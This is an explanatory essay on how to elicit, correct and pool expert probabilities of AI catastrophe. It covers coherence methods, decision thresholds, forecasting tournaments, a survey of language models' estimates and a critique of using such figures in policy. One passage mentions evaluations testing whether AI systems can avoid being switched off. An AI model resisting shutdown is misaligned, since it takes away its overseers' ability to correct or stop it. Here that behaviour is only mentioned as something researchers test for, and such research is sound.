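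Suppose an expert's real opinions are 2% to 6% for loss of control, 1% to 3% for misuse and 3% to 9% for either. These ranges are consistent because they contain figures that fit together, such as 4%, 2% and 6%. But if the expert has to give exact figures in a survey, they might pick 6%, 3% and 5%. Each figure is within its range, but together they are contradictory, because either outcome can't be less likely than loss of control alone. The contradiction would result from requiring more precision than the expert's opinions had.

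A bookmaker can't exploit an expert who buys only at the bottom of each of these ranges and sells only at the top. The expert would pay $2 and $1 for the first two tickets and ask $9 for the third, so making all three trades would earn them $6 whatever happened. Answers to the urn procedure can also be read as ranges. An expert who is indifferent at 4.2% when betting on a disaster and at 85% when betting against one might think its probability is between 4.2% and 15%. In that case the gap measures how imprecise the belief is, and there may be no exact probability to recover by correcting for it.

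Savage considered letting people leave some pairs of options unranked, but suspected that the theory would lose much of its power and gain little realism. He also rejected assigning probabilities to probabilities. If an expert thinks 2% and 8% are equally likely to be the right figure, their overall probability is the average, 5%, which is again a single number. In a later edition of his book, he mentioned a more promising possibility, a set of probabilities with no weights attached, which therefore can't be averaged into a single number.

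Ranges have problems too. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 3%, an expert whose range is 2% to 6% can't tell from that range alone whether to recommend it. The limits can also be as hard to choose as a single figure, since someone who can't choose between 4% and 5% may not be able to choose between a lower limit of 2% and one of 2.5%. An expert whose range is wide enough to include both 5% and 1 in 15 million has almost no opinion about the risk.

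An interviewer can check whether imprecision explains a contradiction by asking for ranges in both formats. If an expert gives 1% to 8% in percentages and 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 in odds, the ranges overlap, so a single imprecise belief could explain both. Imprecision couldn't explain the contradiction if the expert's odds ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, because that range doesn't overlap with the percentages.

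### Telling a noisy belief from no belief

The simplest test is to ask the same people again after they have had time to forget their answers. Let B be the variance of people's beliefs, in orders of magnitude, and E the variance of their random errors. If the beliefs haven't changed, the correlation between the two rounds of answers should be

r = B / (B + E).

Suppose experts' beliefs typically differ from the average by a factor of 10, and errors typically multiply or divide an answer by about 3. The correlation is then about 0.8, and averaging a few answers from each person would work well. If errors are typically a factor of 100, the correlation falls to 0.2, and a single answer reveals very little about what that person believes.

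A high correlation doesn't prove that an expert has a considered belief, since someone who writes 5% every time out of habit would also produce one. Researchers should therefore also ask about other risks and check whether the answers change when they should. Someone who gives 5% for extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 is probably repeating a number out of habit.

Another test is to show experts their contradictory answers and ask them to settle on one. Half could answer first in percentages and then in odds, and the other half in the reverse order. If the two groups settle on similar figures, they may have had a belief that the first format distorted. If each group stays near its first answers, much of the final figure comes from the format it started with. The interviewer must not suggest a figure, since the Osnabrück results show that people can readily follow an argument in either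 direction.

The size of a shift also helps show whether random error could explain it. If errors are typically a factor of 3, two answers from one person would usually differ by a factor of about 5. Random error could therefore explain a change from 5% to 10%. It can't plausibly explain a change from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is a factor of 750,000, or more than eight times the usual difference when measured in orders of magnitude.

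A question format could still shift everyone's answers by a similar amount without hiding their beliefs. If the experts who give the highest percentages also give the highest odds, we can at least tell who is more worried. There is little left to measure if that ranking changes with the format. Similarly, an expert might consistently think AI is more dangerous than asteroids without having a stable estimate of either risk.

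### What the answers about AI suggest

The AI researchers' answers pass some of these tests, though not very demanding ones. Only a small minority of respondents to the 2023 survey gave probabilities that fell over time, and the medians for the three versions of the extinction question are close enough that ordinary error could explain the difference. But all three versions asked for percentages, so the medians could also be close because respondents share a habit of choosing round numbers.

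Their dates for full automation are less consistent. The gap between the dates for "all tasks" and "all occupations" is too large and has persisted for too long to be random error. It's hard to believe that most respondents already had a date and reported it inaccurately. They probably worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind, as Shafer would expect, though the gap doesn't prove that any individual was incoherent.

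The public's answers in percentages differ from its answers in odds by far more than random error could explain, which is the clearest sign that people lack a belief to report. They may lack only a belief about the size of the risk, since AI's share of the total was roughly the same in both formats.

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are more likely than AI researchers in general to have real probabilities to report, because months of argument hardly changed their answers. Stubbornness could also explain this, and only asking the question in a different format could help distinguish the two explanations. For AI researchers in general, the evidence suggests a rough belief that a catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously. It doesn't show that someone who answers 5% has an opinion precise enough to distinguish 5% from 2% or 10%.

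### Coherent answers can still be wrong

Konek describes a result from Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* that any incoherent set of probabilities can be made more coherent in at least one way that also makes it more accurate, whatever happens. The expert's three answers illustrate this, with error measured as the sum of the squared differences between the answers and the truth, which is 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't.

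| By 2040 | Error of 6%, 3%, 5% | Error of 4.7%, 1.7%, 6.3% | Error of 6%, 3%, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster through loss of control | 1.7870 | 1.7865 | 1.7126 |
| Disaster through misuse | 1.8470 | 1.8465 | 1.7726 |
| No such disaster | 0.0070 | 0.0065 | 0.0126 |

Changing the answers to the nearest coherent set reduces the error in every row, but only by 0.0005. Raising "either" to 9% is just as coherent but less accurate if there is no disaster, so an expert who only corrects the arithmetic may end up with less accurate answers.

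A coherent expert can have a far larger error than an incoherent one. If no such disaster happens by 2040, an expert who gave coherent answers of 60%, 30% and 90% will have a total squared error of 1.26, which is 180 times that of the expert whose answers of 6%, 3% and 5% were inconsistent.

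## Correcting an incoherent set of estimates

An expert who gives 6% for a disaster through loss of control, 3% for one through misuse and 5% for either must change at least one figure. They could raise "either" to 9%, lower loss of control to 2%, or move all three a little. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, point out that anyone can make a set of answers coherent by adjusting it arbitrarily, so coherence alone is no reason to prefer one repair to another. To choose well, the expert needs some idea of which answers are likely to be least accurate.

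Analysts often avoid the choice. Some ask only the questions their calculation needs, so the answers can't contradict each other. If the expert had answered only the question about "either", the analyst would have recorded 5% without discovering the inconsistency. Others decide in advance which answers to prioritize. For example, they may trust a figure built up from its parts more than a direct answer, in which case they would use 9% here.

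### Asking the expert again

The most obvious remedy is to show the expert all three answers and ask which should change. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, thinks a proper revision should involve this kind of careful reassessment by the expert.

The reply can show what went wrong. The expert may have forgotten about misuse when answering the question about "either", in which case that answer should be corrected to 9%. Or they may think that the two routes overlap, because someone could deliberately release an AI system that then escapes their control. The expert's 5% would then need to rise by only one point. A formula that assumes the routes are exclusive would not account for this overlap.

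Asking again takes time, and a survey team would have to contact people twice. Experts may also choose the easiest repair, changing the total rather than the two parts. Nau warns that with many related questions, the constraints may be too numerous or subtle for anyone to keep in mind.

A formula can help by giving the expert a suggestion to react to. Brown and Lindley describe how Novick and Lindley took a person's two contradictory utility curves, fitted a third between them, and asked the person whether it was plausible. An interviewer could do the same with probabilities, though some experts might accept the suggestion just because it came from a formula.

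### Splitting the excess by least squares

The usual formula changes the answers as little as possible, measuring the change by the sum of the squared adjustments. Write a, b and t for the corrected percentages for loss of control, misuse and either. The method minimises

(a − 6)² + (b − 3)² + (t − 5)²

subject to a + b = t.

The two parts exceed the total by 6 + 3 − 5 = 4 percentage points. Lowering either part by a point closes the gap by a point, and so does raising the total. Squaring penalizes one large adjustment more than several small ones, so the sum of squared adjustments is smallest when the 4 points are split equally among the three figures. Each part therefore falls by about 1.33 points, and the total rises by the same amount.

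| | Stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6% | 4.7% |
| Misuse | 3% | 1.7% |
| Either | 5% | 6.3% |

The squared adjustments add up to 5.3, compared with 16 if the expert changes only the total.

An equal split makes sense if all three answers are equally reliable. If they aren't, the least reliable should move furthest. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, give a general formula in which each answer has an error variance, a measure of how far it is likely to be off. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three variances, answer i moves by

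4 × vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + v₃).

To estimate the variances, they asked a person for a range around each answer and treated its width as proportional to the typical error. Suppose our expert gives ranges of 2% to 10% for loss of control, 2% to 4% for misuse and 3% to 7% for either. The widths are 8, 2 and 4 points, and squaring them gives variances in the ratio 16 to 1 to 4. Loss of control then falls by 3.0 points, misuse falls by 0.2 and "either" rises by 0.8. The corrected figures are 3.0%, 2.8% and 5.8%. The two routes are now about equally likely, although the expert originally thought loss of control twice as likely as misuse.

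Brown and Lindley suggest basing the weights on stability, meaning how much each answer would probably shift if the person thought about it more. This fits how people informally revise their opinions, but Brown and Lindley acknowledge that the rationale for this approach isn't fully developed.

### Why the choice of distance matters

Least squares in percentage points treats a change from 3% to 2% the same as one from 50% to 49%. For small probabilities this can give absurd results. If the expert had said 6%, 1% and 3%, the excess would again be 4 points, and an equal split would put misuse at −0.3%. Forbidding negative answers gives 4.5%, 0% and 4.5%, so misuse would have zero probability even though the expert had given it a 1% chance.

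One alternative is to measure the changes in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

and for small probabilities, equal changes in log-odds are close to equal changes in ratio. Halving 2% then counts for about as much as halving 0.2%. Lindley and colleagues prefer this scale because people's errors are usually smaller, in percentage points, near 0% and 100% than near 50%.

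The probabilities themselves must still satisfy a + b = t, so the solution no longer has a simple formula and a computer has to search for it. Lindley and colleagues offer a shortcut that uses the ordinary least-squares formula with each variance proportional to p²(1 − p)².

| Method | Loss of control | Misuse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 4.7% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| Log-odds, exact | 4.7% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
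| Log-odds, shortcut | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.4% |

The misuse estimate falls by almost half in the first row but by only about an eighth in the second. The shortcut is inaccurate here because the corrections are not small compared with the probabilities.

In one of their own examples, Lindley and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether they corrected estimates in percentage points or in log-odds. A person had put the chance of an energy crisis at 70%, and the corrected figure was 67% on both scales. The choice matters much more for probabilities near zero. Suppose someone gives 5% and 1 in 15 million for the same event, which were the public's median answers under two question formats. The midpoint is 2.5% in percentage points but about 1 in 17,000 in log-odds, more than 400 times lower. Choosing a scale means assuming either that errors in small probabilities add or that they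 multiply.

A third option is to minimise the sum of the adjustments without squaring them. This doesn't give a unique solution in the example. Raising "either" to 9%, lowering loss of control to 2% and splitting the excess equally each change the answers by a total of 4 points. If the expert were even slightly less sure of one answer, only that answer would change. Nau similarly objects that small changes in the weights could have a large effect on the result.

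### When the contradiction involves multiplication

Answers can also conflict when one should be the product of two others. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at everything this century and a 10% chance of a disaster if it does, but says 8% when asked directly about the disaster. If the disaster can't happen without such AI, the first two answers imply 5%.

Lindley and colleagues treat the direct answer and the product as two measurements of one quantity, and give more weight to whichever has the smaller error. If each stated figure is off by about the same number of percentage points, the product is more reliable, because multiplying by 10% or 50% shrinks the errors. The corrected figure is

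8% + (5% − 8%) / (1 + 0.1² + 0.5²) = 5.6%.

If errors instead multiply or divide each answer by a typical factor, the product is less reliable than the direct answer because it contains two such errors. Averaging the logarithms with double weight on the direct answer gives 6.8%. The assumption about errors therefore also determines whether an estimate built from steps deserves more weight than a direct one.

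Extra questions are most useful when their errors are independent. In the energy example, the person also estimated the chance of a crisis with and without a breakthrough in solar power. These extra answers tripled the precision of the corrected estimate when the errors were independent, but raised it by only half when the errors had correlations of 0.5. Someone who is too worried about AI will probably overstate the risk at every step, so a long list of related questions can add much less information than its length suggests.

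### Two ways to use the answers as evidence

Lindley and colleagues offer two justifications for correcting answers, which they call the internal and external approaches. The internal approach treats the stated answers, q, as coherent beliefs, π, plus error. By Bayes' theorem,

P(π given q) ∝ P(q given π) × P(π),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right describes the errors, and the second describes what the expert was likely to believe before anyone asked.

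Least squares is the special case in which the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, and nothing is known in advance about the expert's beliefs. The most probable coherent beliefs are then those that minimise the sum of the squared adjustments. The correction also makes each figure more precise. With three answers and one constraint, the variance of each falls by a third, so a typical error of 2 percentage points, measured against the expert's beliefs rather than the truth, becomes about 1.6.

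The external approach doesn't need the expert to have coherent beliefs. An investigator who already has a probability for the disaster, D, treats the three answers as evidence, like the reading on an instrument. In terms of odds,

P(D given q) / P(not D given q) = P(D) / P(not D) × P(q given D) / P(q given not D).

Suppose an investigator thinks an expert is twice as likely to answer 6%, 3% and 5% when a disaster is coming as when one isn't. On hearing those answers, the investigator doubles their odds of a disaster. An investigator who started at 1% moves to about 2%, and one who started at 10% moves to about 18%. Neither ends up at 6.3% or has to make the answers add up first.

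The two approaches can differ a lot. In one of Lindley and colleagues' examples, a person gives 60% for an event and 30% for its opposite. The second answer implies 70% for the event, and the internal approach gives 65%. The external approach gives 77% if the investigator starts at 50% and considers the person a good judge, whose belief is typically about 73% in things that turn out to be true and 27% in things that don't. Answers like 60% and 30% are then much more likely if the event happens than if it doesn't. In an extreme case, if a forecaster always says 60% before a rainy day and 40% before a dry one, a listener who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 60%.

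An investigator can learn this about a weather forecaster from past forecasts. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so the factor of two in the example would be a guess. Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements may be very difficult even in ordinary cases. The internal approach avoids these judgements, but it estimates only what the expert believes. The investigator can use that estimate as their own probability only if they would adopt the expert's coherent belief on learning it.

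Both approaches also assume that the person making the correction is coherent. A critic could ask why anyone else should do better than experts who contradict themselves. Lindley and colleagues reply that coherence has to be assumed at some point, or each correction would need correcting in turn. They think it reasonable to expect coherence from someone reflecting calmly with pencil and paper, who could be the same expert.

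### Working with ranges

Nau's simpler alternative doesn't require anyone to describe the distribution of errors. For each event, the expert gives a lower and an upper probability, which Nau defines as the prices at which the expert would buy and sell a bet. A computer then finds the lowest and highest coherent values within all the ranges using linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a sum when the quantities in it have to stay within given limits.

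Let x be the probability of a disaster through loss of control, y the probability of one through misuse and z the probability of no such disaster. None can be negative, and they must add up to 100%. Suppose the expert gives the ranges in the middle column below, centred on 6%, 3% and 5%. To find the limits for "either", the program minimises and then maximises x + y while keeping every quantity within its range.

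| | Stated range | Coherent range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 4% to 8% | 4% to 5% |
| Misuse | 2% to 4% | 2% to 3% |
| Either | 3% to 7% | 6% to 7% |

This is easy to check by hand. "Either" must be at least 4% + 2% = 6%. Loss of control can be at most 7% - 2% = 5%, because "either" is at most 7% and misuse is at least 2%. The ranges are now much narrower, although the expert has given no new information.

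This precision depends on the expert meaning the stated limits literally. If the upper limit for "either" had been 8% instead of 7%, the range for loss of control would have been 4% to 6%, twice as wide. An expert who chose the limits casually could end up with a narrow range that excludes what they really think.

If the ranges are too narrow to fit together, or the expert has given exact figures, the program can find the smallest allowance that, applied equally to every estimate, makes them fit. For 6%, 3% and 5%, the allowance is 1.33 percentage points, and it gives the same corrected figures as least squares. Nau shows that the two methods agree in simple cases like this. The allowance also matches the $1.33 that a bookmaker could win for certain per $100 of tickets, because finding the smallest correction and finding the most profitable set of bets are two forms of the same calculation.

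Nau tried the program on a set of answers from Lindley and colleagues' paper, in which one of the three authors had estimated how likely another was to die of various causes. The probabilities for heart failure, cancer, other diseases and unnatural causes added up to 95%, and the answers about natural deaths alone were inconsistent with these figures. The program raised each of the four figures by a little over one percentage point. Nau suggests that people change the weights and look at several coherent alternatives until they are satisfied with one, rather than accept such results automatically.

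### Whether correction improves accuracy

Corrected figures are useful to a decision maker only if they are closer to the truth than the originals. *Probability bootstrapping* (1997) reports that fitting a coherent set of probabilities to incoherent judgements brought them closer to the observed frequencies in two domains. In a later study, *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but the researchers found coherent sets close to them.

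Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi extended this to groups in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006). Their method takes estimates from a panel, whose members may have judged different events, and looks for the single coherent set that best represents them. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls the idea behind it "minimal mutilation", or changing the experts' opinions no more than necessary.

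With a panel, the result can depend on whether we correct each expert's estimates before or after averaging them. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) gives an example in which Amira assigns 50% to a flu pandemic in a certain year and 10% to no pandemic, while Benito assigns 20% and 60%. If we correct by least squares in percentage points, the probability of a pandemic is 50% in either order. If we make the corrections in log-odds, correcting first gives 52% and averaging first still gives 50%.

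Correcting a large panel's estimates also takes a lot of computing. Thirty yes-or-no events can combine in more than a billion ways, and a straightforward program would have to assign a probability to each combination. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues developed a faster method for such cases and tested it on real data in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*.

### Giving coherent experts more weight

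Contradictions may also show whose answers to trust. People who understand a subject may find it easier to give estimates that fit together, so giving coherent members more weight could improve a group's forecast. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) develops ways to combine forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions. In tests on sports and economic forecasts, weighting people by their coherence improved the group's accuracy.

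The largest test used forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor analysed nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people, roughly 30 each, in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011). Correcting the estimates with more weight on people who seemed more credible produced significantly more accurate combined forecasts than correcting them with equal weights. This comparison doesn't show whether correction itself improves on the raw answers.

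*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) applies the same idea when only one event is of interest and the related questions serve mainly to measure coherence. *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* (Olson and Karvetski, 2013) needed only two extra estimates for each question of interest, so the method need not make a survey much longer. If the event of interest is a catastrophe from either loss of control or misuse, the expert's separate estimates for each could serve as the two extra estimates.

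The extra questions can ask for ratios instead of percentages, such as how many times more likely one event is than another. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports an experiment that used both kinds of question. Ratio questions might suit AI risk, since the public's estimates of AI's share of extinction risk were much steadier than its estimates of the total risk.

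Other evidence is less encouraging. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, review two of their own studies, from 1988 and 1994, that found no relation between how coherent people were and how well calibrated they were. In the first study, they also calculated the probabilities of combined events from people's simpler estimates. The calculated probabilities were coherent but no better calibrated than people's direct answers. Wright and colleagues add that combining biased estimates magnifies the bias. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found support for using coherence as a sign of knowledge, but also found that weighting by coherence sometimes made forecasts less accurate, especially when the weighting was most extreme.

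The two sets of findings are compatible because Wright and colleagues looked only at calibration, so coherent people could still be better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Weighting is most likely to work when the contradictions come from ignorance of the subject rather than from haste or weak arithmetic.

### Why the gains may not carry over to AI catastrophe

Researchers could measure all of these gains because the outcomes became known. After an election, they can check whether the most coherent forecasters were also the most accurate, and stop weighting by coherence if they weren't. Nobody can run this check on estimates of extinction. AI researchers who give consistent answers may have read the questions more carefully without knowing more about how AI might cause a disaster.

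Weighting could also favour low estimates for no good reason. Suppose a second expert gives 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.5%, one-tenth of the first expert's answers. The two experts are equally inconsistent when measured by ratio, but the second expert's excess is only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 4 for the first. Weighting people by the inverse of this excess would count the second expert ten times as much. After least-squares correction, the weighted average for "either" would be 1.2%, compared with 3.5% with equal weights. Someone who answers 0% to everything is coherent and would get the greatest weight. Measuring incoherence as a ratio would treat the first two experts equally, but election forecasts can't show whether it is the better measure for very small probabilities, because many of them lie far from zero.

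Correction also does not remove any error that the answers share. Raising "either" from 5% to 6.3% moves the estimate slightly closer to the truth if the true probability of an AI disaster is 20%, but further from it if the true probability is 0.1%.

A good forecasting record would allow a more direct correction. If the events that someone rates at 30% happen only 20% of the time, others can read that person's 30% as 20%. But this takes a long series of resolved forecasts, and it is separate from making answers coherent. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proves that coherent forecasters who learn the outcomes as they go must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. If they adjust their own forecasts because of a poor record, they are incoherent by the standards of the theory, even if the adjustment is sensible.

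Wright and colleagues conclude that when analysts can't check judgements against outcomes, as with events in the far future, they can only make sure that the judgements are coherent. Analysts can do only a little of this with existing AI surveys, because each respondent sees so few related questions about extinction.

A survey could ask each expert for several related estimates about AI, including some that can be checked within a few years, such as the chances of serious accidents from different causes. Researchers could then test whether correction and weighting improve forecasts about AI. If these methods didn't improve forecasts of accidents, there would be little reason to trust them for forecasts of extinction.

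## Using estimates on which experts disagree

A government that is considering a precaution doesn't need an exact probability of disaster. It needs to know whether the probability is high enough to justify the cost. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share d of a risk that would cause a loss L. If the disaster has probability p without the measure, the measure prevents an expected loss of pdL, so it is worth taking if

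p > C / (dL).

Experts who disagree widely about p can still recommend the same decision if their estimates all lie on the same side of this threshold.

### When disagreement matters

Suppose experts put the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people by 2040 at between 0.1% and 20%. If a government counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the total loss, L, is $10 trillion. The costs and effects in this table are invented.

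| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | $500 million | 10% | 0.05% |
| Delaying the most powerful systems | $100 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Halting AI development | $4 trillion | 100% | 40% |

All the experts should support the safety tests. Even at 0.1%, the tests prevent an expected loss of $1 billion and cost half that. The experts should also all reject the halt, because nobody's answer is above 40%. Their answers lead to different decisions about the delay. At 0.1% it prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, a twentieth of its cost, but at 20% it prevents an expected loss of $1 trillion, ten times its cost. Better estimates of p would therefore help most with the decision about the delay.

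The effect of the measure matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If the tests removed only 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the probability needed to justify them would rise to 0.5%, and the experts would disagree about the tests too. Surveys of AI researchers include questions about the probability of catastrophe but rarely about how much a measure would reduce it.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed little

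In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on existential risk from AI, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were eleven "concerned" experts on the subject and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

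The median among the concerned participants fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the median among the sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians differ by a factor of about 170, but some later sources quote the starting figures, which differ by a factor of 250. Lohn, for example, gives 25% and 0.1%, and in one place calls them probabilities of extinction, although the participants were estimating something broader.

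Even this small shift had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Lack of effort or misunderstanding can't easily explain why the gap stayed so wide. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

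The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI systems, would find a system with certain dangerous abilities, such as avoiding being switched off. The institute picked a typical pair of participants, one from each side, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. It calculated that learning the result would, on average, narrow the gap to 21.5 points.

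The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned participants 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Because this question covered both a longer period and more outcomes, we can't tell which change brought the groups closer.

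Much of the disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more. New data about AI may not settle these differences quickly.

The participants sometimes agreed more about policy than about probability. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. For a loss that large, either probability would be high enough to justify many measures.

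### Median, mean and geometric mean of odds

Decision makers who can't wait for experts to agree often pool their answers into one figure. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 0.2%, 3%, 10% and 20%. The median is 3% and the mean is 6.7%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. An analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back:

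o = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5), p = o / (1 + o).

This gives 1.7%. The table also shows what happens if one expert changes their answer.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 3%, 10%, 20% | 3% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.001% | 3% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Highest answer rises to 60% | 3% | 14.7% | 2.5% |

With the original answers, the median and the mean are above the 2% threshold for the delay, but the geometric mean of odds is below it, so the decision would depend on the pooling method.

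The mean suits a decision maker who thinks that one of the experts has the right probability and that each is equally likely to be that expert, because it then follows from the rules of probability. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if every expert is judging the same evidence and their errors multiply or divide the odds. But a single answer of 0% reduces it to zero, and some AI researchers do answer 0%. Extreme answers have little effect on the median, which is a drawback if the people who give them know something the others don't.

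Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. For a yes-or-no event, this means taking the geometric mean of their odds. He says he prefers it to averaging because the order in which an analyst combines the experts' estimates doesn't affect the result, but this is also true of averaging if the analyst keeps track of the weights. A better reason is that the analyst can pool before or after new evidence arrives and get the same result. If all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too. With averaging, the results differ, since averaging the updated probabilities gives 11.6%, while averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 12.5%.

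Analysts who publish a pooled figure can also report how many experts gave estimates on each side of the threshold. Here three of the five gave estimates above 2%, and that count is more useful to someone deciding about the delay than any of the three pooled figures alone.

### What follows if experts are independent

Pooling assumes that the experts are interpreting much the same evidence differently. If each had evidence that the others lacked, their answers should reinforce one another. In Lohn's example, two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Combining their answers as independent sources gives 4.2%, lower than either.

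This result depends on a starting probability of 50%. Both experts' estimates are below that, so the calculation treats each as separate evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If the starting probability is 1% instead, it treats both estimates as strong evidence of danger and gives 81%. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the experts' evidence is independent can therefore make a large error in either direction.

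Independence also determines how much confidence we should take from agreement. If n people's errors have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 people are worth about two.

### Agreement among 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, five times at each of a model's reasoning settings. At the default settings, the median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question gave between 0% and 70%.

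Part of this contrast comes from the method. Kauk had one answer from each researcher but averaged five from each model, and those five varied a good deal. His figures suggest that single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 percentage points instead of 4.6. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was 23 points, so the models would still have agreed far more closely.

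Kauk thinks the 241 models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, because developers train the models on overlapping collections of human writing and adjust their behaviour in similar ways. That writing probably includes published surveys on this question, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Someone who overlooked this and treated the models as 241 independent experts would conclude that the risk is almost certainly near 10%. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

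Typical estimates rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable, so the models weren't simply repeating one figure. Newer models' estimates varied less than older ones' but weren't higher. These patterns could mean that more capable models assess the risk more accurately, or that their training data and methods differ. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from training to see whether the models still give similar answers. His study used one English prompt, so it can't show how stable the 10% estimate is.

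AI researchers read the same papers and the same headlines about earlier surveys, so a thousand matching answers from them may also be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent answers would be.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard such estimates. They say a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so to those who disagree. If it banned companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, the companies could fairly ask where its estimate of the risk came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting the risk as research.

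Past cases are one possible basis for an estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and their results might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

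Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to work out how often one should occur, and physicists can use data on nuclear tests to estimate the damage. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate when powerful AI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain, but this comparison doesn't help predict whether people will keep control of it.

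The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to distinguish from zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

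Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether they exaggerate small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they give 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better logarithmic score.

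The number of events needed depends heavily on how the test is set up. If both forecasters judged the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. The cautious forecaster would expect ten to happen, but only about five would. Researchers could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration with a well-chosen set of questions. But they would need far more questions to test probabilities near one in a million, and skill on those questions might not carry over to AI.

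Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to choose a figure near the top of their range.

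This last argument is weaker than it looks. As they note, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the range. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 2% are equally likely to be right should report about 1%. That is half of the higher figure and 100 times the lower one, but it is also the figure needed to calculate expected loss.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how people use the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic if it were about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears.

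They would have governments adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The threshold formula can express this. If a measure has other benefits worth B, it is worth taking when

p > (C − B) / (dL).

If B exceeds C, the right-hand side is negative, so nobody needs to estimate p. Security rules that pay for themselves by preventing ordinary cybercrime would be an example.

### Replies to the critique

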